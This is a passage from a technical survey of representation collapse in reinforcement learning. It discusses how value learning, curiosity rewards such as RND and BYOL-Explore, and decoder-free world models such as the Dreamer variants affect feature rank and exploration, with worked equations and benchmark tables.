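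Hazards that the agent can't influence are a more serious omission. A driver does not control the other cars but has to avoid them. If a car moves unpredictably, recording it increases the prediction loss. If it moves predictably, recording it does not increase that loss, but neither loss requires it. *Sensorimotor World Models* acknowledges that its encoder may discard information needed for later tasks, and calls this "a feature rather than a bug". That is reasonable only if those tasks depend only on what the agent controls.

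One answer is to sort the information instead of discarding it. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses an inverse dynamics loss to divide the latent space into controllable and uncontrollable parts, and reports better robustness than with the standard loss. Another answer is to combine action recovery with a spread penalty. Toso and colleagues did this in CartPole without losing performance, but the penalty doesn't ensure that the extra variation represents hazards.

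Action recovery also depends on the data. If the recorded action never changes, even a constant encoder has zero inverse dynamics loss. If the recorded driver brakes whenever a warning lamp is on, h can infer braking from the lamp, and the encoder may keep the lamp without representing what braking does. More varied actions would break this correlation, but they are hard to collect where they matter most. The theorem on reachable directions assumes freely varied actions from almost every starting state, which for a real walking robot would include states in which it is about to fall.

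## Whether value learning preserves features or destroys them

Many agents never predict rewards and rely on value learning to keep their latent states informative. Ni and colleagues proved that this works if the value estimates are exact, but the estimates are wrong early in training. Value learning can therefore do this only if it doesn't destroy the encoder's features while the estimates are still wrong.

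### Value estimates as self-prediction

A value network computes a vector of features φ(s, a) in its last hidden layer and multiplies it by a weight vector w to get the value Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). TD learning minimizes

(r + γQ̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

where Q̄ usually comes from a delayed copy of the network and passes no gradient. Tang and colleagues describe this as self-prediction specialized to values.

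| | Self-prediction | TD learning |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | next latent state | current value |
| Target, network's part | z′ | γQ̄(s′, a′) |
| Target, environment's part | none | r |
| Constants with zero loss if rewards vary | all | none |
| Constants with zero loss if all rewards are zero | all | zero |

The latent-prediction target and the TD target both move during training. If the reward is always zero, the network produces the whole TD target, as it does the latent target. But a constant value estimate c then matches its TD target only if c = γc, which means c = 0 when the discount factor γ is below 1.

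### When every reward is zero

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analysed how TD learning moves towards its solution. If V is a table with one value per state, T is the transition matrix and R lists the expected rewards, very small updates give

dV/dt = −(I − γT)V + R.

With R = 0, a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks at the rate 1 − γλ. In the two-state world that switches with probability 0.9, and with γ = 0.99, the constant pattern shrinks at a rate of 0.01, while the pattern that separates A from B shrinks at 1.79. If A starts at 1 and B at 0, their estimated values are 0.58 and 0.41 at time 1, and both are 0.48 at time 5. The two estimates become indistinguishable long before they approach their true value of zero.

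Slow patterns last longest, so the values pick up information about the transitions even without a reward. Lyle and Rowland see this as a benefit of TD learning. Monte Carlo learning, which uses the total reward that followed as its target, shrinks all patterns at the same rate. TD learning also favours different patterns from self-prediction. The trace objective of self-prediction depends on λ², so self-prediction keeps the alternating lamp (λ = −1), while TD learning without rewards erases it faster than any other pattern.

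Lyle and Rowland proved that features follow the same equation if the network has very many outputs, all predicting the same values with fixed random weights. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, concluded from this that if an agent never receives a reward, its features converge to zero in every state. Stop-gradient doesn't prevent this collapse, because the target is a discounted average of the current estimates, and moving the estimates towards it makes them smaller.

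A network with one output can behave differently if its output weights also train. As Lyle and Rowland point out, it can reach zero values by shrinking w, after which the features hardly change. When features and weights learn at the same speed, their equations are

dΦ/dt = δwᵀ and dw/dt = Φᵀδ

where the rows of Φ are the states' features and δ lists the TD errors. By the product rule, ΦᵀΦ and wwᵀ both change at the rate Φᵀδwᵀ + wδᵀΦ, so their difference stays constant. This is similar to the non-collapse theorem for self-prediction. Since wwᵀ has rank 1, training one output can remove at most one of the directions that the features start with, and training M outputs can remove at most M. But this calculation treats the encoder as a table. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the features of others.

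### Falling rank in Q-learning

Features can also lose rank when rewards are frequent. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) measured srank at the 99 percent threshold in Q-learning agents on grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots. Q-learning is TD learning that uses the best next action in its target. They call it implicit under-parameterization when a large network comes to behave like a small one.

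In offline learning, where agents train on a fixed set of recordings, srank fell on all three kinds of task after an initial period. On Atari it often ended between 20 and 100 out of 512, and the agents' scores generally fell with it. A dataset four times as large did not prevent the drop. In online learning, where agents keep collecting data, more training updates per environment step made srank fall earlier and worsened scores.

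Kumar and colleagues ran several controls to find out why the rank fell. It still fell when they restarted the network from random weights in every round of training, and when they estimated the values of one fixed policy, but it did not collapse when they replaced the TD target with Monte Carlo returns. They concluded that the cause was bootstrapping, using the network's own estimates as targets.

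Their first explanation models training as a series of rounds, each fitting the values to targets from the previous round. Suppose each fit multiplies its targets by a matrix A that slightly shrinks them. After k rounds, starting from zero,

Q = A(I + S + S² + … + Sᵏ⁻¹)R, with S = γTA.

After k rounds, a pattern that S multiplies by s has a factor of 1 + s + … + sᵏ⁻¹ in the sum. This factor is 1 for every pattern after one round, but with more rounds it approaches 10 for s = 0.9 and 1.11 for s = 0.1. A few patterns therefore come to dominate the sum, and its srank falls.

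However, the same thing happens when every fit is perfect. With A = I, the sum approaches (I − γT)⁻¹, the matrix that turns rewards into correct values. In this model, the harm comes from the imperfect fits, and a falling rank alone doesn't mean the network has lost anything it needs.

The second explanation uses a deep linear network, which multiplies several weight matrices with no nonlinear steps between them. Gradient descent changes the network's large singular values faster than its small ones, which lowers srank within a round. New rewards and transitions in the target can raise srank. But once the estimates are nearly correct, each target is close to the previous estimate, so the targets do little to restore the lost rank. The proof represents the unknown effect of gradient descent with an explicit penalty on srank. It shows how a bias toward low rank would accumulate over rounds,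 but not how strong that bias is in a real network.

To counteract the drop, Kumar and colleagues penalized the difference between the squares of the largest and smallest singular values. With offline Atari data, the penalty improved DQN, a standard Q-learning agent, on all 16 games, with a median gain of 74.5 percent. It improved CQL, which lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, on 11 of the 16, with a median gain of 14.1 percent. In online training, it raised the median score of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, by 20.6 percent but lowered DQN's by 11.5 percent. The researchers say the penalty treats a symptom rather than the root cause.

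### Actions missing from the data

In a follow-up study, *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) narrowed down the cause by training networks on recordings of two Atari games and varying only how they computed the target. They tracked the dot product of the features of consecutive state-action pairs.

| Target | Dot product during training |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo return | stays low |
| TD, recorded next action | stays low |
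| TD, next action sampled from the recorded policy | keeps rising |
| TD, best next action | keeps rising |

Bootstrapping alone cannot be the cause, because the method in the second row also uses it. The networks in the last two rows evaluated actions that might not occur in the data for that state, although in the third row the recorded policy could have chosen those actions. Kumar and colleagues call the growing dot products feature co-adaptation.

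A single transition shows why this can be harmful. Suppose the current pair has the feature 1, the next pair has the feature 2, and the reward is zero. With weight w, the value estimates are w and 2w, and with γ = 0.99 the target is 1.98w. Every update moves w further from zero, its correct value. If the next pair also appeared in the data as a current pair, its own updates could correct the error. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that TD learning with fixed features cannot converge if the dot products of consecutive features add up to at least 1/γ times the features' total squared length.

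They also explain why training favours large dot products. In a network with many more weights than data points, many sets of weights fit the data equally well. The noise in gradient descent then pushes the weights towards lower values of

Σ ‖∇Q(s, a)‖² − γ Σ ∇Q(s, a) · ∇Q(s′, a′)

under a simplified model of that noise. For the output weights, the gradient ∇Q equals φ, so larger dot products lower the second part. If the next pairs are the same pairs as the current ones in a different order, the first part always outweighs the second, and the expression is lowest when the features are small. With unseen actions, nothing limits the dot products in this way.

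The DR3 method adds the sum of these dot products to the loss as a penalty. Kumar and colleagues tested it on 17 Atari games with CQL and with REM, which combines several value estimates. The scores below are averaged over all of training, and higher is better.

| Recorded data | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
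| First 10% | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

With DR3, the rank typically did not collapse, although shortening the feature vectors while their rank stayed low would also have reduced the penalty. DR3 also raised CQL's median score by 31.5 percent, more than twice the gain from the earlier rank penalty. These results suggest that low rank is partly a side effect of co-adaptation. Even with DR3, however, scores fell somewhat from their peak in long runs.

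### Capacity loss and sparse rewards

Lyle and colleagues studied a different problem they call capacity loss, in which a network trained on a sequence of changing targets becomes slower to fit new ones. They trained each checkpoint from three kinds of Atari agent to reproduce the outputs of a new random network. In most games, later checkpoints did this modestly worse than earlier ones. In a simpler test, networks learned 30 random functions of 1,000 digit images, one after another. Small networks got worse at this, while networks with about a million weights got better.

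The researchers also divided the feature table by the square root of its number of rows, then counted the singular values above a fixed threshold of 0.01. Unlike srank, this count falls to zero when all the features shrink to zero. Several agents lost rank in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. QR-DQN, which has many outputs because it estimates the whole distribution of future reward, was affected most. This fits the theory, which predicts the strongest collapse when there are many outputs and no reward. Agents in Pong, which has frequent rewards, had higher rank.

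In a version of Pong with fewer rewards, the agent in one unlucky run solved the game only after its features recovered from collapse. Lyle and colleagues conclude that an agent needs features of sufficiently high rank to learn, but that high rank doesn't guarantee learning.

Their remedy, InFeR, gives the network extra outputs and trains them to keep the values they had at the start, multiplied by a constant:

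L = average of Σᵢ (gᵢ(x; θ) − βgᵢ(x; θ₀))²

where θ₀ stands for the initial weights. They used ten outputs and β = 100. In Montezuma's Revenge, a version of DQN with very simple exploration had earned no reward at all, but with InFeR it overtook Rainbow in the last 40 million of 200 million frames. Poor exploration therefore can't fully explain the earlier failure. InFeR also raised Rainbow's average over 57 games, although it slowed learning in some of them, including Asteroids.

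Feeding random features directly to the last layer did not help, so InFeR must work by changing how the earlier layers train. Guo and colleagues had added a random target like InFeR's to PBL without effect, perhaps because PBL's self-prediction loss already preserved the agent's features.

### The dispute over rank and return

*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether low rank causes poor performance, in which case one could choose between agents by their rank. It used offline data from Atari and two other sets of tasks. With one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates, agents with higher rank earned more reward. With more models and a wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Changing the activation function or adding an auxiliary loss could raise the rank without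 improving the score.

They also found that rank has different meanings at different points in training. In the first phase, the agent learns simple behaviour and its rank falls to a minimum. In the second, it learns more complex behaviour and earns high rewards. Some agents then enter a third phase, in which the network loses capacity and performance can drop. Low rank can therefore occur in an agent that has barely started learning or in one that has trained for too long.

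Rank did correlate strongly with return in DQN agents with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) after many updates on a fixed dataset. This is close to the setting in which Kumar and colleagues first reported the problem, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. A falling rank may be a useful warning within one training setup, but rank is a poor way to compare agents with different setups.

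The rank penalty limits the largest singular value, which also limits the length of the features and therefore the dot products that DR3 targets. The penalty may have helped for that reason, rather than because low rank itself does harm.

### Inactive units and lost ability to learn

Individual units can also become dormant, meaning that they respond to almost no inputs. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that a dormant unit receives almost no gradient, so its weights stop changing and the network has less usable capacity. According to *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), Sokar and colleagues showed in 2023 that dormant units accumulate in reinforcement learning agents, and that resetting them helps the agents keep learning.

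But the number of completely dead units is also an unreliable measure of how much ability to learn a network has lost, according to evidence cited in *Why Units Die*. *SingularClip* describes two other causes of this loss: gradients from earlier tasks can conflict with those from the current one, and growing weights can slow learning. The second applies when multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Doubling the weights then halves the gradient, so learning can stall even if every unit is active.

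*Stagnant Neuron* (2026) found another problem in teams of agents whose individual values feed into a shared mixing network. Many of the network's units were stagnant, which is different from being dormant, and having more stagnant units correlated with slower learning. Reset methods designed for dormant units did not help. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) makes the related criticism that reset methods improve results without explaining why networks lose the ability to learn.

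Effective rank and dormancy can also give conflicting evidence of collapse. *PRIME* (2026) trained agents to control simulated drones that provide emergency communications. It compared the PRIME method with others, including MAPPO, a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from action values. MAPPO had the highest effective rank, about 8 to 10, but 40 to 45 percent of its units were dormant. The PRIME method performed better with a rank of 7 to 8 and 10 to 20 percent dormant units. The paper suggests that noise from dormant units inflated MAPPO's rank, which is doubtful because units that barely respond add little variation. The result comes from one narrow application, so it is weak evidence about policy-gradient agents in general.

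Larger networks may solve only part of the problem. Lyle and colleagues found that larger networks resisted capacity loss better, and that doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed the harm InFeR did in some games. But the theory behind DR3 applies to networks with far more weights than data points, so making a network larger is unlikely to prevent co-adaptation.

### What TD learning and self-prediction share

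Value learning most resembles self-prediction when it collapses without rewards, because the network then produces its whole target, as it does in self-prediction. But stop-gradient removes the pressure to shrink in self-prediction but not in value learning.

Feature co-adaptation resembles representation collapse because it also makes consecutive states harder to distinguish, but it comes from evaluating actions missing from the data. Self-prediction avoids this because it computes its target from the observation that actually followed. Features can also grow during co-adaptation, whereas self-prediction with an online target makes latent states shrink.

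Capacity loss is a more general problem because it concerns how well a network can learn, not what its latent states currently contain. Self-prediction targets also change throughout training, so the encoder could in principle lose capacity even while its latent states are well spread.

Value learning therefore does not reliably prevent collapse in agents that rarely find rewards. This fits the loss of rank that Ni and colleagues saw on the MiniGrid tasks in agents trained on values alone. Schwarzer and colleagues' suggestion that value learning protects SPR from collapse remains plausible for games with frequent rewards.

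## Whether prediction error remains a useful curiosity reward

Value learning can erase an agent's features when rewards are rare, and random behaviour seldom finds rare rewards. A curiosity reward gives such an agent something else to learn from. The agent computes it for itself, usually as the error of its own prediction:

r = ‖g(z, a) − z′‖²

Self-prediction trains the encoder and predictor to make this error small, while the policy is trained to reach situations where it is large. Ideally, the agent goes where its model is poor, collects data there, and moves on once the model has improved. Most agents add a small multiple of r to the environment's reward.

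With a constant encoder, the curiosity reward r is zero even in a room the agent has never entered. If the environment gives no reward either, no reward signal trains the policy to prefer one action to another, and directed exploration stops. In practice, an encoder may be constant only on the images it was trained on, so a very unusual image could still produce a prediction error, though this isn't guaranteed.

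### Learned, collapsed or random

The reward can also fade because the agent has learned, or persist because the outcome is random. In the two-state world that switches with probability 0.9, with latent values of 1 and −1, a predictor that always outputs zero has an expected error of 1. Training lowers this to 0.36, so 0.64 of the original reward came from something the agent could learn. The remaining 0.36 comes from chance, and the agent keeps receiving it however long it watches.

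Now suppose the world's dynamics change so that its state stays the same with probability 0.9. The old predictor's error rises to 2.92, a strong signal that there is something new to learn. If an online target had already shrunk the latent values to 0.01 and −0.01, the same change would produce an error of only 0.00029.

A television showing white noise is impossible to predict, so the reward for prediction error never fades and an agent that seeks it may never leave. Researchers call this the noisy television problem.

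| Case | Error in familiar places | Error in unseen places | Spread of latent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned | near zero | high | wide |
| The encoder has collapsed | near zero | near zero | near zero |
| Outcomes are random | stays high | high | wide |

Testing the predictor on observations from places the agent hasn't visited can distinguish learning from collapse, as can measuring the variance of the latent states. To identify randomness, one can return a simulator to the same state and repeat the same action. If the outcomes differ, at least part of the error is irreducible. Without a simulator, one can train a copy of the predictor for longer on stored data. If the error stays high, the cause may be randomness, but it may also be that the predictor is too small or that the agent can't observe everything it needs.

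### Inverse dynamics features

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues reward an agent with the error in predicting its encoder's next latent state. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) keeps this reward informative by training the encoder to recover actions. World models used the same loss to prevent collapse years later. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (2020), which presents a way to keep training an agent after deployment, also uses action recovery instead of latent prediction to avoid the constant solution.

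Pathak and colleagues wanted features that cover what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, but not leaves moving in the wind. An encoder trained to recover the agent's actions can leave out the leaves, but it may also leave out the other car, as with the hazards discussed earlier.

In tests of ICM in a 3D maze of nine rooms, curiosity was crucial to reaching the only external reward, which was about 350 steps from the farthest starting point. In the video game Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on curiosity alone crossed a significant part of the first level, and this training helped it explore later levels faster.

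### Comparing four kinds of features

It was unclear whether learned features were necessary until Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments for *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They compared raw pixels, the outputs of a fixed random network, the latent means of a variational autoencoder (which learns to reconstruct images), and inverse dynamics features. They argue that good features should be compact, and also stable so that the reward doesn't change merely because the encoder does. The features should also contain enough information about the observation, and collapse destroys that information.

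| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | yes | no | yes |
| Random network | yes | maybe | maybe |
| Variational autoencoder | no | yes | yes |
| Inverse dynamics | no | yes | maybe |

Predicting pixels worked badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Autoencoder features did no better than random or inverse dynamics features and were somewhat unstable. Agents collected more game reward than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games with inverse dynamics features and in 70 percent with random features. Inverse dynamics features beat random features in only 55 percent of the games.

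A fixed random network can't collapse during training, so its good results show that a curiosity reward doesn't need learned features in visually simple games. Learned features may transfer better. After training on the first level of Super Mario Bros., random and inverse dynamics features both helped on another level that looked similar, but only inverse dynamics features helped on one with a night-time colour scheme.

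Neither kind of encoder solved the noisy television problem. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Curious agents typically learned to reach the goal every time when there was no television. Adding one slowed learning drastically, although some agents still succeeded after long training. Representing the television helps an encoder trained to recover actions, because a change of channel reveals which action the agent took.

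### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND), introduced by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removes the next step from the prediction altogether. A fixed random network f turns each observation into a vector, and a second network f̂ learns to reproduce that vector from the same observation:

r = ‖f̂(o) − f(o)‖²

The error is small for observations like those f̂ has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. In a test with handwritten digits, the team trained f̂ on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new examples of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it increased.

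Training never changes f, so the target can't collapse, but it can be uninformative from the start. If the observations have the wrong scale for the random weights, the outputs of f may hardly vary. RND therefore normalizes each input dimension using its running mean and standard deviation, then clips the result to between −5 and 5. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the need for suitable initial weights as one of RND's two serious drawbacks.

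The reward also disappears as f̂ gets better at imitating f. If f̂ learned to copy f on every possible input, the agent would earn no reward even in places it had never seen. The reward would then look as it does after collapse, although the outputs of f would still be well spread. The digit test suggests that ordinary training doesn't generalize that far, at least in a simple setting.

Because f(o) depends only on the current observation, uncertainty about what happens next doesn't add to the error. To test how much this matters, Burda and colleagues changed only the prediction task, so that the network had to predict the random features of the next observation from the current observation and action. The games sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, a standard way to add chance that is known as sticky actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must find its way through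 many rooms, RND scored 8,152 and the version that predicted the next step scored 400. An agent without curiosity scored 2,497 and an average human 4,753.

The next-step agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't predict whether a repeated action would carry it across, so its prediction error stayed high. Both versions had a fixed target, so the difference between them can't be due to collapse.

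RND's reward also led to some odd behaviour. After collecting the game rewards it could reach reliably, the agent often kept jumping over a moving skull or passing between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that it did this because such dangerous situations remained rare in its experience.

A more recent variant, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), samples the target's output from a normal distribution and computes the reward from statistics of these samples, which allows an analysis of how the reward converges. The analysis assumes that different states have independent distributions. The paper acknowledges that this may not hold, because neural networks estimate the distributions and may assign similar distributions to similar states.

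### One loss for the representation and the reward

BYOL-Explore, by Guo and colleagues, uses learned targets, so collapse is possible again. An encoder turns each image into a vector, and a recurrent network combines these vectors with past actions into a summary of the agent's history. A second recurrent network starts from this summary and receives only the actions that follow. A predictor uses the second network's state at each step to predict the encoding of that step's observation, up to K steps ahead, with K = 8 on Atari and 10 in 3D tasks.

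An EMA copy of the encoder supplies the targets. The loss first scales both vectors to length 1:

L = ‖ŷ/‖ŷ‖ − ỹ/‖ỹ‖‖²

where ŷ is the guess and ỹ the target. It ranges from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 4 for opposite ones. The reward for reaching an observation is the sum of the errors of all the earlier guesses about it. The same errors therefore train the representation and guide the policy.

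Guo and colleagues tested the agent on the ten Atari games where exploration is hardest and on DM-HARD-8, a set of eight 3D tasks in which the agent must handle objects in the right order to reach a large apple. They trained a single agent on all eight tasks. In the table, 0 is random play and 100 is human performance. Higher scores count as 100, and the results are averages over three runs.

| Agent | Atari | DM-HARD-8 |
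|---|---|---|
| BYOL-Explore | 94 | 70 |
| No clipping of rewards | 93 | 65 |
| Prediction one step ahead | 98 | 51 |
| Separate networks for curiosity and policy | 81 | not tested |
| Fixed random targets | 7 | 20 |
| RND | 78 | 14 |
| ICM | 57 | 12 |
| No curiosity reward | 63 | 7 |

Earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make significant progress on the DM-HARD-8 tasks. BYOL-Explore beat humans on four of them, but it scored zero on one that required remembering a sensor and did poorly at pushing blocks. Predicting further ahead helped on DM-HARD-8, where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. On Atari, predicting only one step ahead slightly raised the capped average score but lowered the uncapped median from 332 to 200.

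The version with separate networks is the most relevant to collapse, because the encoder that produced its curiosity reward learned only from the prediction loss. By default, the policy's losses also train the encoder and might protect it, as Schwarzer and colleagues suggested for SPR. The agent with separate networks still scored 81, well above the 63 of an agent without curiosity, so its reward must have remained informative. This supports the view that the training procedure can prevent complete collapse, though the score can't rule out partial collapse.

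Fixed random targets can't collapse, but the version of BYOL-Explore that used them had by far the lowest Atari score. Guo and colleagues conclude that learned targets are vital, which seems too strong, since RND also has a fixed target and scored 78. In the fixed-target version of BYOL-Explore, the prediction loss also trained the policy's encoder, with a weight of 5 on Atari, and may have damaged it. On DM-HARD-8, both fixed-target methods achieved the top score on a task that mainly required moving around, but failed at most tasks that involved objects and tools. Guo and colleagues argue that predicting random features encourages an agent to explore space rather than what objects do.

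### How normalization can amplify a shrinking error

Prediction errors get smaller during training, so BYOL-Explore divides them by a running estimate of their standard deviation:

σ = √(variance of recent errors + 10⁻⁸)

It then subtracts the running average of the divided errors and sets negative results to zero. This clipping lets the agent concentrate on the observations it predicted worst. Without clipping, the median Atari score fell from 332 to 181.

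Normalization keeps the reward at a useful scale for the policy, but it also hides any drop in the size of the errors that collapse causes. If the errors have a standard deviation of s, the normalized errors have a standard deviation of s/√(s² + 10⁻⁸).

| Raw standard deviation | After normalization |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.71 |
| 0.00001 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0 |

After normalization, errors a hundred times smaller produce rewards of the same size as before. As an encoder collapses, the policy receives full-sized rewards for tiny remaining differences, which may have nothing to do with novelty. Clipping doesn't help, because some errors are above average however small they all are. The normalized reward fades only near the floor of 10⁻⁸, so it can look normal until collapse is almost complete. The raw error and the spread of the latent states are better warning signs.

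This result follows from the formula, but BYOL-Explore's high scores suggest that its encoder did not collapse this far. Normalization can also cause problems once the agent has learned everything predictable, because most of the remaining error then comes from chance, and dividing by σ scales it up.

### Removing chance from the reward

BYOL-Explore did well in fairly deterministic environments, but *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) showed that randomness can trap it. Self-prediction can keep unpredictable features even though its trace objective favours predictable ones. An encoder that outputs hundreds of numbers can have room for both, and stop-gradient removes the pressure to shrink the unpredictable ones.

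The variant BYOL-Hindsight changes what the agent has to predict. After each step, a generator network takes the outcome as input and produces a vector u, which should contain only the unpredictable part of that outcome. Another network then reconstructs the next latent state from the history, the action and u. For a coin flip, u records the side that came up, so the reconstruction is exact and the coin earns no reward.

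The generator could cheat by copying the whole next state into u, which would remove the reward for everything. A second term prevents this:

r = (1/λ) ‖z′ − ẑ′‖² + ln [p(u | z, a) / p(u)]

where ẑ′ is the reconstruction and λ sets the balance. Averaged over u, the second term is zero only if u is independent of the current state and action. A fair coin's next side is independent of both, so storing it in u adds nothing. The next state of the alternating lamp depends entirely on its current one. Storing it in u would add ln(1/0.5) = 0.69, so the lamp has to be predicted in the ordinary way.

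Since these probabilities are unknown, another network estimates the ratio by comparing the real u with vectors from other steps. Jarrett and colleagues prove that, with ideal networks, the reward falls to zero even in a random world. For a small enough λ, the reward is also at least the KL divergence between the world's true behaviour and the agent's model, so it doesn't vanish while there is still something to learn.

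They first tested the variant in a small maze with four moving obstacles, over three runs. The agents received no reward from the environment.

| Source of chance | BYOL-Explore | RND | BYOL-Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | explores the maze | explores, then loses interest | explores the maze |
| Obstacles move at random | rarely passes the second | explores the maze | explores the maze |
| A quarter of frames contain random pixels | does poorly | does worse than without noise | explores the maze |
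| One action produces random pixels | repeats that action | does much worse | explores the maze |

RND has difficulty with random pixels even though its target is deterministic. Each noisy image is new, so the predictor network may never learn the right output for all of them.

In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no game reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while BYOL-Hindsight explored most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. On the ten hardest Atari games with sticky actions, BYOL-Hindsight improved most results, but each result came from a single run.

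BYOL-Hindsight addresses randomness rather than collapse. If the encoder and u are both constant, the reconstruction is perfect and u is independent of everything, so both terms of the reward are zero. The method still depends on its EMA target and training procedure to keep the latent states distinct.

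## Which remedies work best in control from pixels

An added loss can raise the score of an agent that learns from images for three reasons, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which one applies. The loss may prevent collapse, filter out distractions such as a moving background, or stabilize value learning by giving the encoder a steadier training signal than the agent's changing value estimates.

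Varying the test conditions can help show why a loss improves control. If the loss prevents collapse, removing it should reduce the spread of latent states even on clean images. If it filters out distractions, its advantage should grow as researchers add more distractions. If it stabilizes value learning, it should help most when rewards or data are scarce.

### Distraction without collapse

In *Policy-shaped prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) built an environment in which a world model fails even though its latent states hold plenty of information. They placed a simulated robot in front of a 16-by-16 grid of coloured squares. The time step and the robot's last action determined which of 2,500 such backgrounds appeared, so the background was intricate, perfectly predictable and useless for control.

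DreamerV3 learned to reproduce the background very well, but its reconstructions blurred the robot or replaced it with background. Effective rank would probably not have revealed the problem, since a model that tracks thousands of backgrounds needs varied latent states.

Removing the decoder isn't enough to solve this, because encoding a perfectly predictable background doesn't increase a latent prediction loss either. DreamerPro, a version of Dreamer that doesn't reconstruct images, also did badly, as did two methods designed to separate distractions from the task. DrQ-v2, which has no world model and trains its encoder through reinforcement learning alone, lost some performance but was much more robust.

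Hutson and colleagues changed how much each pixel counts in DreamerV3's reconstruction loss. They measure how strongly each pixel affects the policy's action, then average this over each object, which a pretrained image model outlines. If wᵢ is the result for pixel i, rescaled so that the average over the image is 1, the pixel's weight is

0.9wᵢ + 0.1.

Suppose the robot covers 5 percent of the image, and its pixels affect the action 20 times as strongly as background pixels do. This method raises the robot's share of the total weight from 5 percent, under equal weighting, to 47 percent. A second change discourages the image encoder from recording the previous action, which the model already receives as an input.

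Hutson and colleagues report that their method was about twice as robust to the hardest distractions and performed similarly to earlier agents when there were no distractions. This pattern is consistent with the method filtering out distractions rather than preventing collapse. They tested only two tasks, a running cheetah and a standing hopper, with three runs each, and the results varied widely between runs.

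### World models without a decoder

*R2-Dreamer* replaces the decoder with a loss that penalizes correlations between different dimensions of the latent state, which makes them less redundant. The loss is based on Barlow Twins, a method developed for images. Earlier decoder-free agents relied on randomly altering the images to prevent collapse, but *R2-Dreamer* doesn't need to.

On two standard sets of robot control tasks, the agent performed about as well as DreamerV3 and a decoder-free agent that used altered images. It trained 1.59 times as fast as DreamerV3. The agent made large gains on tasks with tiny but important objects. All three agents had some protection against collapse, so these gains probably come from what information its latent states contain rather than how spread out they are.

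*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) replaces DreamerV3's image reconstruction with latent prediction. Its encoder turns each image into a deterministic vector that doesn't depend on the model's memory. A predictor estimates this vector from the memory, and the loss compares the directions of the two vectors. The target has a stop-gradient but no EMA copy. Hauri and Zenke follow the theory of Tang and colleagues by making the predictor's part of the model learn faster than the rest.

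The agent was tested on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, with a million steps of experience. The score favours breadth, so achieving something new in 1 percent of episodes raises it more than improving an existing success rate from 90 to 100 percent.

| Agent | Crafter score (%) |
|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 |
| DreamerV3 | 14.5 |
| Dreamer-CDP, reward prediction does not train the latent states | 12.7 |
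| MuDreamer | 7.3 |
| Dreamer-CDP without the KL terms | 6.3 |
| DreamerPro | 4.7 |
| Dreamer-CDP without latent prediction | 3.2 |

The scores for Dreamer-CDP and MuDreamer are averages over seven runs, while those for DreamerV3 and DreamerPro come from earlier papers. The difference between Dreamer-CDP and DreamerV3 is within the variation between runs. DreamerV3 also collected more total reward, 11.7 to 9.8, so the two agents are equal only on the measure that favours breadth. A version of Dreamer that changed only which stored experiences it trained on most often scored 19.4, a larger gain than any change of loss in the table.

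The low score without latent prediction is consistent with posterior collapse, since the remaining KL terms favor latent states that ignore the image. It could also have occurred without collapse, because the encoder lost its main source of training. The version in which reward prediction did not train the latent states still scored 12.7, so latent prediction with a stop-gradient can keep latent states useful without training from rewards.

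MuDreamer trains its world model to predict actions and values. It matched Dreamer on Atari and simulated robots but scored only half as much as Dreamer on Crafter. Hauri and Zenke suggest that actions carry too little information in Crafter. If they are right, how well the fourth view's remedy works depends heavily on the environment.

### Predicting latent states by removing noise

*JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model by diffusion. It adds random noise to the next latent state and trains a network to recover the clean state from the noisy one, the last few latent states and the actions. To predict future states, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in several steps.

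The noise doesn't stop the encoder from mapping every input to the same constant, because the network can output that constant whatever noisy value it receives. Lim and colleagues therefore stop gradients through the target and set the encoder's learning rate to 0.3 times the network's. The encoder also learns from predicting rewards and when games end, so the agent combines the first two views.

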